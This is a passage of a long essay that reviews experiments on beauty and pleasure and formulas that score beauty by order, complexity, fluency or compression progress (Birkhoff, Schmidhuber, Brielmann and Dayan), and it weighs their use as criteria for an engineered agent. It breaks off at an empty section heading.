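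Some experimenters have compared judgements of beauty with judgements of liking, which is closer to what an engineer needs. Che, Sun and colleagues, in *The role of working memory capacity in evaluative judgments*, had one group judge the beauty of works of art and another judge how much they liked them, while both remembered the positions of one, three or five dots in a grid. Remembering the dots slowed judgements of beauty but not of liking. Skov and Nadal (2021), in their review *The Nature of Beauty*, describe an experiment of their own in which memory load changed neither kind of rating, but people judging beauty made more mistakes on the memory task and responded more slowly than people judging liking. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective interference of liking and beauty judgements on affective working memory*, asked sixty people to judge pictures while remembering either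 the feeling or the brightness of ones seen earlier, and report that the two judgements interfere with memory selectively.

These results suggest that deciding whether something is beautiful takes more effort than deciding whether one likes it. The extra effort need not come from a special kind of pleasure. Two people may enjoy a painting equally, but the one who has to decide whether "beautiful" is the right word may have more to consider. The results are still useful to an engineer because they suggest that asking raters whether something is beautiful differs from asking whether they like it.

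An engineer could also copy the 2-back experiment by restricting an agent's memory and checking which of its valuations fall. But this test would probably pick out anything that takes effort to enjoy, including a crossword.

### What people feel when they find something beautiful

Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli (2021), in *Beauty, the feeling*, asked people about many feelings at once. They ran ten experiments with a total of 851 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants looked at pictures or listened to hit songs, and others recalled an experience of intense beauty. They rated the beauty they felt from 1 to 7 and answered other questions on the same scale. Nuzzo is a philosopher who specialises in Kant and Hegel, and the three researchers devised the first set of questions by imagining what such philosophers would ask someone to find out whether she had really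 experienced beauty.

They then fitted a formula that predicts a person's beauty rating from that person's other answers. It starts at 0.34 and adds a fixed amount for each point on the other scales. Three scales had most of the influence: the feeling that the thing is beautiful to everyone (0.23 per point), pleasure (0.21), and the wish to continue the experience (0.20). Feeling alive added 0.08, feeling free of desire 0.07, feeling connected to the thing 0.06, and letting the mind wander 0.05. Longing and wanting to understand the thing more each added 0.04. Surprise and the sense that the thing tells a story made no reliable difference.

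If someone gives a picture the middle rating, 4, on every question, the formula predicts a beauty rating of about 4.1. If the picture gives the greatest possible pleasure, with nothing else changed, the prediction rises to only 4.8. If the person also very much wants to keep looking and is sure that everyone would find the picture beautiful, it rises to 6.1. In practice, these feelings tend to rise and fall together. The formula accounts for 72% of the variation in beauty ratings, and its typical error is about one point.

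The fit is impressive, but the formula predicts one feeling from a person's reports of other feelings. A machine that sees only the picture would first have to predict those other feelings, such as how much pleasure the picture gives and whether people would want to keep looking. Some of the formula's accuracy also comes from the wording of the questions. To measure perceived universality, Brielmann and colleagues asked, "Is this image beautiful to everyone?" Someone who finds a picture ugly is unlikely to say yes, so the answer partly reflects the beauty rating it is supposed to predict.

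The question also tests Kant's second mark poorly, because it asks participants to predict whether others will agree, not to judge whether they ought to. The formula gives little support to his first mark, disinterestedness. Feeling free of desire adds only 0.07 per point, and longing, described in the questionnaire as unfulfilled desire, adds something too. But the participants judged only pictures and songs, so the formula can't show how well freedom from desire would separate beauty from the pleasure of eating candy.

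Brielmann and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Kant came closest of seven philosophers to describing what people feel. They scored how strongly each philosopher linked each of eleven feelings to beauty, then compared these scores with the survey. Kant's scores had the highest correlation, at 0.74, followed by Plato's at 0.46, and Hegel's had the lowest, at −0.36. The three researchers assigned the scores themselves, and with only eleven feelings, a different reading of one or two passages could change the result.

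A formula based on a second set of questions, drawn from psychological theories, accounted for 70% of the variation in beauty ratings. Ratings rose with pleasure, being moved, harmony among varied parts, meaningfulness, and the feeling that the experience exceeded expectations. Each extra point of pleasure went with a beauty rating 0.28 higher for pictures but only 0.07 higher for songs. Learning from the experience had no consistent link with beauty for pictures, but each extra point of learning went with a rating about 0.27 higher for songs. Brielmann and colleagues, whose table gives the figure for songs, say that learning had no consistent link with beauty, but their results do not rule out theories that connect the two.

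The averages also don't apply to everyone. For 64 of 176 participants in one analysis and 51 of 174 in another, beauty ratings had little to do with their other answers. A criterion built from these feelings would therefore work poorly for roughly a third of the people it was meant to describe.

### Remembered beauty and remembered relief

All these feelings might accompany any good experience, so Brielmann and colleagues asked another hundred Americans to remember an experience of intense relief. They chose relief because it is strongly positive but, unlike joy, doesn't usually produce memories that people think of as beautiful. Participants spent at least a minute recalling the experience, described it in writing, and answered the same fourteen questions that others had answered about beauty. The researchers excluded ten who had not followed the instructions, which left 90.

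This experiment is the closest of those described so far to the test an agent would need, because it compares beauty directly with another pleasure. The table shows the results next to the formula for pictures and songs.

| Feeling | Beauty points added per point, for pictures and songs | Remembered relief compared with remembered beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived universality | 0.23 | No clear difference |
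| Pleasure | 0.21 | Lower |
| Wish to continue | 0.20 | Lower |
| Feeling alive | 0.08 | Lower |
| Feeling free of desire | 0.07 | Lower |
| Felt connections | 0.06 | Lower |
| Mind wandering | 0.05 | Lower |
| Wanting to understand more | 0.04 | Lower |
| Longing | 0.04 | Lower |
| Telling a story | No reliable effect | Lower |
| Surprise | No reliable effect | No clear difference |

Relief also scored lower on peacefulness, on perfection and, as one would hope, on beauty itself, which makes twelve differences in all. (The overall test that Brielmann and colleagues report must contain a mistake, because the statistic they print, 0.53, is far too small for the significance level they give. The evidence therefore rests on the separate comparisons.)

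Perceived universality had the largest weight in the formula, but it didn't distinguish beauty from relief. A feeling can help rank pictures from ugly to beautiful and still be equally common in another kind of pleasure. An engineer who chose criteria by how well they predict beauty ratings would therefore put universality first, even though it wouldn't help an agent tell beauty from relief.

These results are not enough to conclude that Kant was wrong, however. The questionnaire asked the first group whether their experience was beautiful to everyone, and the second group whether theirs was "a relief to everyone". Almost anyone would be relieved to find a lost child, and a person can say so without demanding that others feel the same. The experimenters could have tested Kant's claim by asking whether someone who felt differently would be making a mistake.

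The wish to continue looks like a more promising criterion. It had one of the largest weights in the formula, and it was weaker for relief than for beauty, as Matthen's theory would predict. But it might well fail to distinguish beauty from the pleasure of candy, which leaves many people wanting more. Brielmann and colleagues describe all the feelings linked to beauty except universality as "uniquely" correlated with it, but a comparison with one other emotion is not enough to show that a feeling is special to beauty.

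People also remembered relief as less pleasant than beauty, which further weakens the comparison. The memories are therefore not contrast pairs, because less pleasure could by itself explain why people felt less alive, less connected and less eager for the experience to continue. Brielmann and colleagues have published their raw data, so anyone could select memories of beauty and of relief with the same pleasure rating and check which differences remain. Any remaining differences would be much better candidates for a criterion.

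Even a reliable difference between averages may be little help in classifying a single memory. The smallest of the twelve differences was 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average). If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a rule that divides them at the midpoint between their averages will classify about 58% of memories correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the differences were larger, and an agent could combine several questions, but comparing averages isn't enough to tell how accurate the combination would be.

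It is also uncertain how far the results apply to other people. All the participants were online workers who answered in English, and only Americans recalled relief. The researchers excluded 102 of the 154 responses from India, including duplicates, one-word answers and text pasted from elsewhere. They report a nearly identical pattern across the three countries, but they compared only memories with the top beauty rating, of which 25 were Indian. Indian participants also reported much more longing than the others.

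### Is beauty just strong pleasure?

All these findings might have a simpler explanation, which is that "beautiful" is what people call a pleasure once it is strong enough. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, raise this possibility. If *P* is the strength of a pleasure and θ is a threshold, the hypothesis is

$$\text{beautiful if and only if } P > \theta$$

If beauty is pleasure above a threshold, then every pleasure above the threshold is beautiful and nothing below it is. Brielmann and Pelli had already concluded the first part from the candy experiment. To test the second, they had 757 people rate the beauty of photographs from a set of 900 that an earlier group had rated for pleasure. Average beauty and average pleasure correlated at 0.75. Photographs were seldom rated above the middle of the range for beauty unless their average pleasure rating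 was above 4 out of 7.

Brielmann and Pelli also measured anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. None of the most anhedonic participants gave an average beauty rating above the overall median, whereas half of the others did. This is good evidence that pleasure contributes to beauty, but it doesn't show that beauty consists only of pleasure, because reduced pleasure could lower beauty ratings even if beauty also depended on other things.

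If the hypothesis that beauty is just strong pleasure were true, engineers would hardly need a separate criterion for beauty. They could take a reward model trained on what people like and use labelled examples to find the score above which people say "beautiful". A very good candy would then count as beautiful and a dull sonata would not. Two equally strong pleasures would always fall on the same side of that threshold. One reliable contrast pair, equally pleasant but with only one member called beautiful, would therefore refute the hypothesis.

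Brielmann and Pelli's own data contain what may be a case of intense beauty without intense pleasure, which contradicts the title of their paper. Photographs of a tornado and of fireworks received almost the same average beauty rating, 5.66 and 5.67, but the tornado scored 2.70 for pleasure and the fireworks 5.95. Brielmann and Pelli take this as a sign that people don't confuse beauty with pleasure.

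A defender of the hypothesis could reply that different people supplied the two sets of ratings. The pleasure scale was also originally called "valence", meaning how positive or negative something is, and a person might rate a photograph of a tornado as negative because tornadoes destroy houses, yet enjoy looking at it. Similarly, the subject of *The Scream* is horrible, but its colours may be a pleasure to look at. To settle this, an experimenter would have to ask the same people how much they enjoy looking at each picture, separately from how they feel about what it shows.

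The claim that every strong pleasure is beautiful also has problems. All the very pleasant photographs were beautiful, but a collection of photographs doesn't include pleasures such as a hot bath or a pay rise. The later study used relief because it is a strong pleasure that people seldom call beautiful. Relief turned out to be less pleasant than beauty, so defenders of the claim can still say that it fell below the threshold. But the threshold explains nothing if they move it after every counterexample. They should fix it in advance and then look for relief, or a massage, that exceeds it but isn't beautiful.

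### Beauty and reward in the brain

If part of the brain responded only to beauty, researchers might be able to identify beauty without relying on what people say. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in the blood to show which brain regions become more active. Skov and Nadal collected 18 fMRI studies of beauty judgements. Most found more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Some researchers have proposed that part of this region is dedicated to beauty.

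Skov and Nadal disagree because analyses that pool many experiments show the same region responding to many kinds of positive evaluation. Activity there may indicate that a person values something, but it does not show whether they find it beautiful. In this way, it is like the single number that a reward model gives to both the candy and the sonata.

Overlapping brain activity does not prove that beauty and another pleasure are the same experience. A scanner averages over many neurons, so beauty and the taste of sugar could involve different cells in one region, or different connections between that region and the rest of the brain. Skov and Nadal acknowledge that the evidence available in 2021 could not rule this out, and they call for experiments that directly compare judgements of beauty with judgements of liking or attractiveness.

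Many existing studies may not have measured beauty. In *Neural Correlates of Visual Aesthetics*, researchers showed people visual textures for four seconds each, and they concede that they may have measured something closer to liking. They expect liking and beauty to produce similar reactions in the brain, but testing that would require a direct comparison. Belfi, Vessel and colleagues (2018) observe that most imaging research treats aesthetic experience as a static event, typically by asking for a single verdict of "beautiful" or "not beautiful".

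One experiment cited by Brielmann, Vale and Pelli does point to a difference. The paintings that people found most moving also activated the default-mode network, a group of brain regions often active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander, while less moving paintings did not. But the experiment again compares strong responses with weak ones, so it can't show whether an equally strong pleasure of another kind would activate the network too.

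Experiments with drugs provide more direct evidence that these pleasures share a mechanism. Naltrexone blocks some of the brain's opioid receptors, which help to produce pleasure. Skov and Nadal report that it reduced heterosexual men's liking for very attractive female faces, and that in another experiment people who took it enjoyed music less. Both experiments measured liking or pleasure, so they don't show whether the drug also changed what participants judged to be beautiful.

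Skov and Nadal argue that such findings contradict the idea that beauty is disinterested, because the brain's reward system helps to motivate behaviour. But this conclusion is too strong, since enjoying a painting can involve the same neurons that respond to food without making a person want to own or sell the painting. The findings are better evidence against a separate brain system for beauty than against Kant's account of what the pleasure is based on.

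Their own hypothesis is that beauty requires both strong pleasure and a match with what the person has learned to count as beautiful. This could explain why someone may love a candy or feel enormous relief without calling either beautiful. It also fits the evidence that judging beauty takes more effort than judging liking, since the person has to make an extra comparison. In support, they cite an experiment in which a painting's style strongly affected how pleasing people found it but had no significant effect on how likeable they found it, which suggests that people look for different things when a question uses a different word.

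The tornado is still hard to explain under this hypothesis if it really gave so little pleasure. A larger problem is that Skov and Nadal don't specify what people have learned to count as beautiful, which an engineer would need to know to program the comparison. They suggest that people may expect a beautiful thing to belong to a certain category, or to be complex, original or unique.

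## Formulas that score the object by order, complexity or ease of perception

A machine can measure an object's complexity without human judgments, and people have long tried to base a criterion for beauty on the balance between complexity and order. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Francis Hutcheson traced beauty to "uniformity amidst variety". The essay *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons* describes how Alexander Gerard, another philosopher of the period, explained the need for both, arguing that perfect uniformity gives no great or lasting pleasure because it leaves the mind idle, while endless variety wears the mind out.

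### Birkhoff's aesthetic measure

In 1933, the American mathematician George David Birkhoff turned this idea into a formula:

$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

Birkhoff thought that perceiving an object takes an effort of attention, which grows with the object's complexity, *C*, and that noticing the object's harmony or symmetry, its order *O*, rewards this effort (Douchová, 2015, *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*). His aesthetic measure, *M*, is therefore the amount of order per unit of effort.

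Birkhoff defined *O* and *C* separately for each class of object. For polygons, *C* is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie, and order is

$$O = V + E + R + HV - F$$

The table gives the terms in simplified form and works out the score for two shapes.

| Term | What it counts | Upright square | Six-pointed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 1 if the left half mirrors the right | 1 | 1 |
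| *E* | 1 if the shape looks well balanced, otherwise 0 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| *R* | Half the number of positions in a full turn that look the same, up to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| *HV* | 2 if every edge is horizontal or vertical, 1 if the edges fit certain slanted grids | 2 | 1 |
| *F* | 1 or 2 for faults such as very sharp angles | 0 | 0 |
| *O* | Total order | 6 | 6 |
| *C* | Lines containing the edges | 4 | 6 |
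| *M* | *O*/*C* | 1.5 | 1 |

No polygon scores higher than the upright square. Order cannot exceed 7, so a shape with five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. The best triangle scores 7/6, and the best of the other four-sided shapes scores 1.25. The same square standing on one corner also scores 1.25, because its edges are no longer horizontal and vertical. Birkhoff accepted that the square came first but warned that such reasoning "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

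Hutcheson had earlier judged beauty by much the same qualities as Birkhoff, but his ranking was nearly the opposite. He thought that regular polygons became more beautiful as they gained sides, until the eye could no longer take them in. Birkhoff divided by complexity, whereas Hutcheson counted it in a shape's favour, and the idea of order and variety doesn't determine who was right.

Critics also object that *M* measures efficiency more than beauty. Multiplying an object's order and complexity by a hundred leaves its score unchanged. If someone extended the count to buildings, a cathedral front with 600 points of order and 400 of complexity would score the same as a bathroom tile with 6 and 4.

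From the 1930s onwards, psychologists asked volunteers which polygons and other objects they preferred. Douchová reports that none of the results supported Birkhoff's formula. Its defenders can reply that these experiments measured preference, not aesthetic judgement. Birkhoff had deliberately left out what he called connotative associations, such as an object's usefulness, much as Kant asked people to ignore what a flower is for. The reply is fair, since people do seem to judge beauty and liking differently, but it only weakens the evidence against the formula and provides none in its favour.

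### From counting lines to counting bits

In the 1950s and 1960s, the French theorist Abraham Moles and the German philosopher Max Bense replaced Birkhoff's hand counts with quantities from information theory. The basic one is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For an image, $p_i$ can be the share of pixels with colour *i*. An all-white image has an entropy of 0 bits per pixel, and one that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1. High entropy replaces complexity, and order is replaced by redundancy, which is how well one can predict some parts of a thing from the others. Nobody has to decide what counts as a fault, and the same calculation works for a photograph or a melody.

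Counting colours doesn't measure where the pixels are, so a checkerboard and television static can have the same entropy. Later researchers therefore turned to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the image. A line or two of code can draw a checkerboard, but a program for static has to list nearly every pixel. No algorithm can find this length for every image, so engineers estimate it from the size of the compressed image file.

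Bense kept Birkhoff's ratio of order to complexity, but Moles multiplied the two. Suppose an image takes up 10,000 bits before compression. Let complexity, *C*, be its size after compression and order, *O*, the number of bits saved.

| Image | *C* | *O* | *O*/*C* | *O* × *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 990,000 |
| Half compressible | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 25,000,000 |
| Static | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

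Dividing order by complexity gives a blank image by far the highest score. Multiplying them gives the highest score to an image that is half compressible, which fits Gerard's view that the mind wants both ease and exercise. But an image that is blank on the left and static on the right is also half compressible, so it would get the highest possible score, although few people would find it more beautiful than a landscape.

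Research on real artworks raises the same doubt. Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors (2021), in *Preferences need inferences*, cite studies in which simple statistics of this kind explained little of how much people appreciated artworks. Ambiguity of meaning, which file size does not measure, mattered more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Special and General Computational Aesthetics*, sensibly conclude that an image's entropy describes the image, and that anyone using it as an aesthetic measure must still show how it relates to aesthetic qualities or to people's evaluations.

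### Ease of perception

In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) explained aesthetic pleasure by processing fluency, the ease with which a perceiver takes in and identifies a stimulus. Symmetry, clarity and familiarity all increase fluency. Fluency feels mildly pleasant, perhaps because it signals that a thing is familiar and so unlikely to do harm. The perceiver takes this pleasure to be a response to the object and so judges the object more favourably.

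The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the ease of perception but kept the object the same. In one, a faint outline flashed by too quickly for participants to notice, followed by a picture of an everyday thing, such as a desk or a bird. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the picture faster and liked it more. In another, people judged circles that stood out strongly or weakly from their background. Contrast affected their judgements when the circles appeared briefly, but not when they stayed on screen for ten seconds, which is long enough for even a faint circle to become easy to see. If people liked contrast itself, it should have mattered at every duration.

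A third experiment tested whether people treat the pleasant feeling as a reaction to the picture. Participants judged pictures while music played, and seeing a related word beforehand made some of the pictures easier to process. Participants who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the easier pictures. Those who were told that the music might affect their feelings showed no such preference, presumably because they attributed their good feeling to the music.

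An engineer could estimate fluency by measuring how quickly a recognition program identifies an image, or how much of a degraded image it needs to do so. The score would depend on the images the program had been given before, which is appropriate because people also find familiar things easier to process.

But fluency is a poor way to tell beauty from other things, because people also draw on it when they judge how loud a sound is or whether a statement is true. Schwarz (2020) applies the same account to judgements of trust, risk and popularity. The experiments also share the weakness of preference data, since most of them asked people what they liked. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this and use "beauty" and "aesthetic pleasure" interchangeably because they consider such judgements closely related. They exclude the pleasure of a cold drink on a hot day, but they rely on Santayana's requirement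 that the pleasure seem to belong to the object, rather than on fluency.

People do not always like what is easiest to perceive. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite a large analysis of repeated-exposure experiments, most of which found that liking rose at first and later fell. In another study, people preferred moderately blurred photographs to both sharp and very blurred ones, probably because moderate blur prompted the most guesses about what the photographs showed.

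Reber and colleagues can explain some of this. Fluency has the most effect when it is unexpected, and people discount the pleasure if they attribute it to something irrelevant. Someone looking at a blank tile may realise that it is easy to see only because there is nothing on it. This explanation is plausible, but a program that used it would have to model what viewers expect and how they explain the ease they feel. A program that measured only recognition speed would still rank the blank tile near the top.

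### The pretty and the beautiful

A more basic objection is that fluency explains prettiness rather than beauty. McCrae (2024), in *A volitional account of aesthetic experience*, describes how the psychologists Thomas Armstrong and Brian Detweiler-Bedell distinguished the two in response to the fluency theory. They thought an easy image gives people mild relief that nothing in it threatens their picture of the world, and they called the result prettiness. In their view, people find beauty in something new or complex when they expect to be able to grasp it and are making progress towards doing so.

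This suits a lot of art better than fluency does. A Bach fugue is hard to follow at first, and much of the pleasure comes from beginning to hear how the voices fit together. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, similarly distinguish pleasure, which comes from ease, from interest, which comes from overcoming difficulty.

McCrae replies that, on this definition, an easy Monday crossword would be pretty and a hard Saturday one beautiful. Matthen's theory had the same problem. Still, the distinction bases the score on how much easier an object becomes rather than how easy it is. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed to measure something close to this.

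### The six cases

Birkhoff's book covers polygons, ornaments, vases, chords, harmony, melody and poetry, but he never explains how to count order in a taste. An agent that used his formula would therefore leave out the taste of candy, but only because nobody had defined a score for it. If the agent judged candy by sight, a square caramel would score as high as a square tile. Fluency, or ease of perception, is less restrictive, since a familiar sweetness is easy to identify and would presumably score well.

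Relief from pain has no shape or file size, so these formulas leave it out for the same reason.

Attractive faces are often symmetrical and close to the average, and both traits make a face easier to process. Some psychologists think that people prefer average faces because such faces indicate a healthy mate. Reber and colleagues point out that people also prefer typical dogs, birds and watches, which suggests that part of a face's appeal is unrelated to desire. But a score based on ease of processing cannot show how much of a particular viewer's pleasure is unrelated to desire.

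Dividing by complexity works best for the short proof, which scores higher than a clumsy proof of the same theorem because it reaches the same result in fewer steps. The rule works badly across different theorems, because a one-line proof of something trivial would score higher than both. Fluency also varies with the reader, and someone who has forgotten what a prime number is will find neither proof easy.

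The sunset scores well because its colours change smoothly and everybody recognises it. But a photograph of a uniformly grey sky would compress even further and score higher on Bense's ratio.

*The Scream* has little symmetry, and its twisting lines would probably earn a low score from anything like Birkhoff's count. The image must have been hard to take in when Munch first showed it, but it is now so famous that most people recognise it at a glance. Its fluency has therefore risen, although the painting hasn't changed. Reber and colleagues avoid this problem by separating beauty from aesthetic value, so that a painting can be valuable without being pleasant. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why *The Scream* is valuable. Both measures would give the same scores to an equally irregular and equally famous advertisement.

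### Sibley's argument against lists of features

In his 1959 article *Aesthetic Concepts*, the British philosopher Frank Sibley argued that choosing better features than Birkhoff's would not help. He separated aesthetic terms, such as "graceful" or "delicate", from non-aesthetic ones, such as "curved" or "pale", which anyone with normal eyesight can apply. A thing's grace depends on its non-aesthetic features, and a small change in a line can destroy it. Yet no description in non-aesthetic terms, however complete, can logically establish that the thing is graceful.

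Anyone who accepts that a figure has four equal straight sides and four right angles has to accept that it is square. Delicacy cannot be inferred from a description in this way. If a friend describes a vase over the telephone as slender, pale and gently curved, those features usually count towards delicacy, but the vase might be insipid instead. One has to look at it to find out.

Sibley also observed that the same feature can count for one work and against another. Regular metre and rhyme, for example, may make one poem powerful and another monotonous. This defeats Birkhoff's scoring method, which gives one point to every polygon with mirror symmetry, whatever its other features. Sibley did allow that features can rule out an aesthetic term. A picture entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish, so a written rule might still help an agent reject candidates.

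This argument only partly applies to a classifier trained on examples, because the classifier does not have to give symmetry a fixed value. It can learn that symmetry helps in one setting and hurts in another. Sibley himself held that grace depends on non-aesthetic features. If two vases that look exactly alike must be equally graceful, then some pattern links appearance to grace, and a network might learn it even if nobody can write it down. Sibley argued that the description never logically guarantees the verdict, which is compatible with predicting the verdict correctly almost every time.

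He had imagined a man who works something like such a classifier. The man has no taste and hides this by collecting generalisations about what sensitive people admire. With shrewd guessing, he would often say the right thing, but he could never be confident, because a slight change in an object might upset his calculations without his noticing.

For an agent that only has to predict what people call beautiful, this is a warning about errors, and engineers can test how common they are. The problem is harder for an agent that has to apply the concept, because when it disagrees with a careful viewer about a new vase, its high score on past vases doesn't show that the viewer is wrong. On Sibley's view, the way to settle the disagreement is to look again, perhaps with a critic pointing out what to notice. A network trained to match past verdicts would need some further reason to count its own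 response to the vase as a second look.

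## Criteria based on what the observer learns

A Bach fugue gets easier to follow with each hearing, but a formula that scores only the object can't measure this because the fugue itself doesn't change. Some researchers have therefore tried to score the change in the listener. Their criteria don't need human ratings, since an engineer can play a tune to a program and measure how well it predicts the notes and how much its predictions have improved.

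### Beauty as a short description

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) imagines an observer that stores everything it perceives. The observer has a compressor, a program that looks for regularities in these records and uses them to store the same information in fewer bits. For example, someone who has seen many faces can store one typical face and record only how each new face differs from it.

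A program that makes predictions can be used to compress data, because an efficient code gives shorter labels to events to which the program assigns a higher probability. An event with probability *p* takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an event with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits.

Let *L*(*D*, *t*) be the number of bits an observer needs at time *t* to encode some new data *D*, such as a face or a tune. In Schmidhuber's theory, fewer bits mean more beauty, which we can write as

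$$B(D, t) = -L(D, t)$$

(One sentence in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) makes beauty proportional to the number of bits. This must be a slip, because he goes on to say that the pattern with the shortest description is the most beautiful.)

Beauty in this sense depends on what the observer already knows. Schmidhuber suggests that Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most listeners can't find its structure, while those who have studied its principles tend to like it more. Beauty also depends on which regularities the compressor can detect. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, although a short program can generate them all.

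Schmidhuber applies this measure only to patterns that the observer considers comparable. It can rank one face against another or one proof against another, but it doesn't determine whether a face is more beautiful than a proof, or how short a description must be for something to count as beautiful. Preference data has a similar gap when raters compare candies only with other candies.

### Interest as progress

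A short description does not hold anyone's attention for long. "Known beauty is boring", Schmidhuber writes, and he defines a separate quantity, interestingness, as the rate at which beauty increases:

$$I(D, t) = \frac{\partial B(D, t)}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial L(D, t)}{\partial t}$$

Suppose a listener first needs 1,000 bits to encode a piece of music. After one hearing she has noticed that the theme keeps returning, so she needs only 600 bits, and after another she needs 590. The table compares the music with a screen of random noise and a blank wall.

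| | Bits at first | After one encounter | After two | First saving | Second saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of music | 1,000 | 600 | 590 | 400 | 10 |
| Noise, new each time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The piece is most beautiful at the end, when it takes only 590 bits to describe, but by then it has almost stopped being interesting. The noise never becomes interesting because it contains nothing to learn. It has to be new each time, since a listener could memorize a recording. If the observer counts the wall as comparable with the other two, the wall is by far the most beautiful of the three.

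Schmidhuber therefore rewards an agent for progress rather than for beauty. An agent that earned reward for short descriptions could sit in a dark room, where nothing ever surprises it. His own agents of 1990 had the opposite problem. They earned reward for making wrong predictions, on the assumption that errors would lead to learning, but such an agent can earn reward forever by watching noise. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. In terms of compression, the reward is

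$$r_{\text{int}} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

where *h* is everything the agent has perceived so far, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are its compressor before and after learning, and *C* is the number of bits that each needs for *h*. Both compressors have to encode the same data. Otherwise, an agent could earn a large reward by turning from a fugue to a blank wall. Because *h* covers the agent's whole past, a listener who works out how one fugue is built may also save bits on every other fugue she remembers.

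This reward doesn't require the fixed balance between order and complexity that Birkhoff, Bense and Moles each tried to find. The same piece of music can be too complex for a beginner, rewarding for a student and too familiar to reward a pianist who has practised it all year.

### A neural-network reading of Kant

Beim Graben (2024) argues in *A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics* that what Schmidhuber calls beauty is only prettiness, and that what he calls interestingness is closer to Kant's idea of beauty. A face near the average is easy to encode but gives the viewer little to work out. Kant's free play requires both imagination and understanding to be active, and Schmidhuber's interestingness, which measures the observer's progress, at least requires activity.

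Beim Graben models free play on a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One, the generator, turns random noise into fake examples, such as pictures of roses. The other, the discriminator, receives real and fake examples and estimates the chance that each is real. If ρ is how common a certain kind of picture is among the real ones and γ how common it is among the fakes, its best estimate is

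$$D^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \gamma}$$

If a kind of picture is three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones, the discriminator estimates a 75% chance that a picture of that kind is real. As the generator improves, this estimate falls towards 50%, until the discriminator does no better than chance. In beim Graben's analogy, the generator corresponds to imagination, the discriminator to understanding, and the convergence of their training to the harmony between the two.

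The analogy explains why a viewer might enjoy exploring a picture more than recognising it, and it fits Kant's remark that a traveller would soon tire of a pepper garden planted in straight rows. But "convergence" has to mean the process of converging. Neither network learns anything after training ends, so on beim Graben's reading the beauty should be gone by then.

The analogy also has the problem that critics found in Kant. Engineers can train such a pair of networks on photographs of car parks as well as roses. If beauty is the progress the networks make, then car parks are also beautiful, at least while the networks are still improving.

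### Brielmann and Dayan: present ease plus future benefit

Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, combine ease and learning in one score. They assume that the senses have a job, which is to predict the world well, and that aesthetic value tells the observer how that job is going. The value of a stimulus is

$$A = r + \Delta V$$

Brielmann and Dayan's slides from 2021, which have the same title, define both terms. The observer's "system state" is a probability distribution over the features of things it might perceive. The immediate sensory reward, *r*, is the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the stimulus, and it is their version of processing fluency. The value of the system state, *V*, is the average sensory reward the observer can expect in future. It is highest when the system state matches the distribution of stimuli that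 the observer expects in the long run:

$$V = K - \mathrm{KL}(p^T \,\|\, X)$$

Here *X* is the system state, $p^T$ is the long-run distribution, *K* is a constant, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly *X* approximates $p^T$. Each stimulus shifts the centre of the system state towards itself. Δ*V* is the resulting change in *V*, which can be negative if the observer learns something that makes later experiences harder to predict.

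Brielmann and Dayan's two terms closely resemble Schmidhuber's. Their *r* is his beauty in different units, since an expected stimulus has a short code. Their Δ*V* resembles his interestingness, but he counts the bits an observer saves on past data, while they count the savings it can expect on future data. Schmidhuber rewards only progress, whereas Brielmann and Dayan add ease (*r*) and progress (Δ*V*) together.

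To see what the addition does, suppose tunes differ only in how complex their rhythm is. A listener's system state is a bell curve whose centre, *m*, starts at 0, and the tunes she will hear in the long run form a bell curve centred on 2. Both curves have width 1. She moves *m* halfway towards each tune she hears. Leaving out constants, a tune with rhythmic complexity *s* has $r = -(s-m)^2/2$, and the value of her state is $V = -(2-m)^2/2$.

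| Rhythm of the tune | *r* | New centre | Δ*V* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, just what she is used to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, a little more complex | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 2, much more complex | −2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −1, a little simpler | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.125 | −1.625 |

She values the slightly more complex tune most. She learns more from the much more complex tune, but it is too hard for her to follow now. The simpler tune is as unfamiliar as the slightly more complex one, but she values it much less because it prepares her for music she will rarely hear.

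Repetition changes these scores. If she hears the slightly complex tune three times in a row, its score falls from 0.375 to 0.219 and then 0.117. The much more complex tune's score rises from −0.5 to −0.125 and then −0.031, as an acquired taste would. Starr (2023), in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, says the model explains why pleasure often rises with complexity or repetition and then declines.

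### How well the model fits

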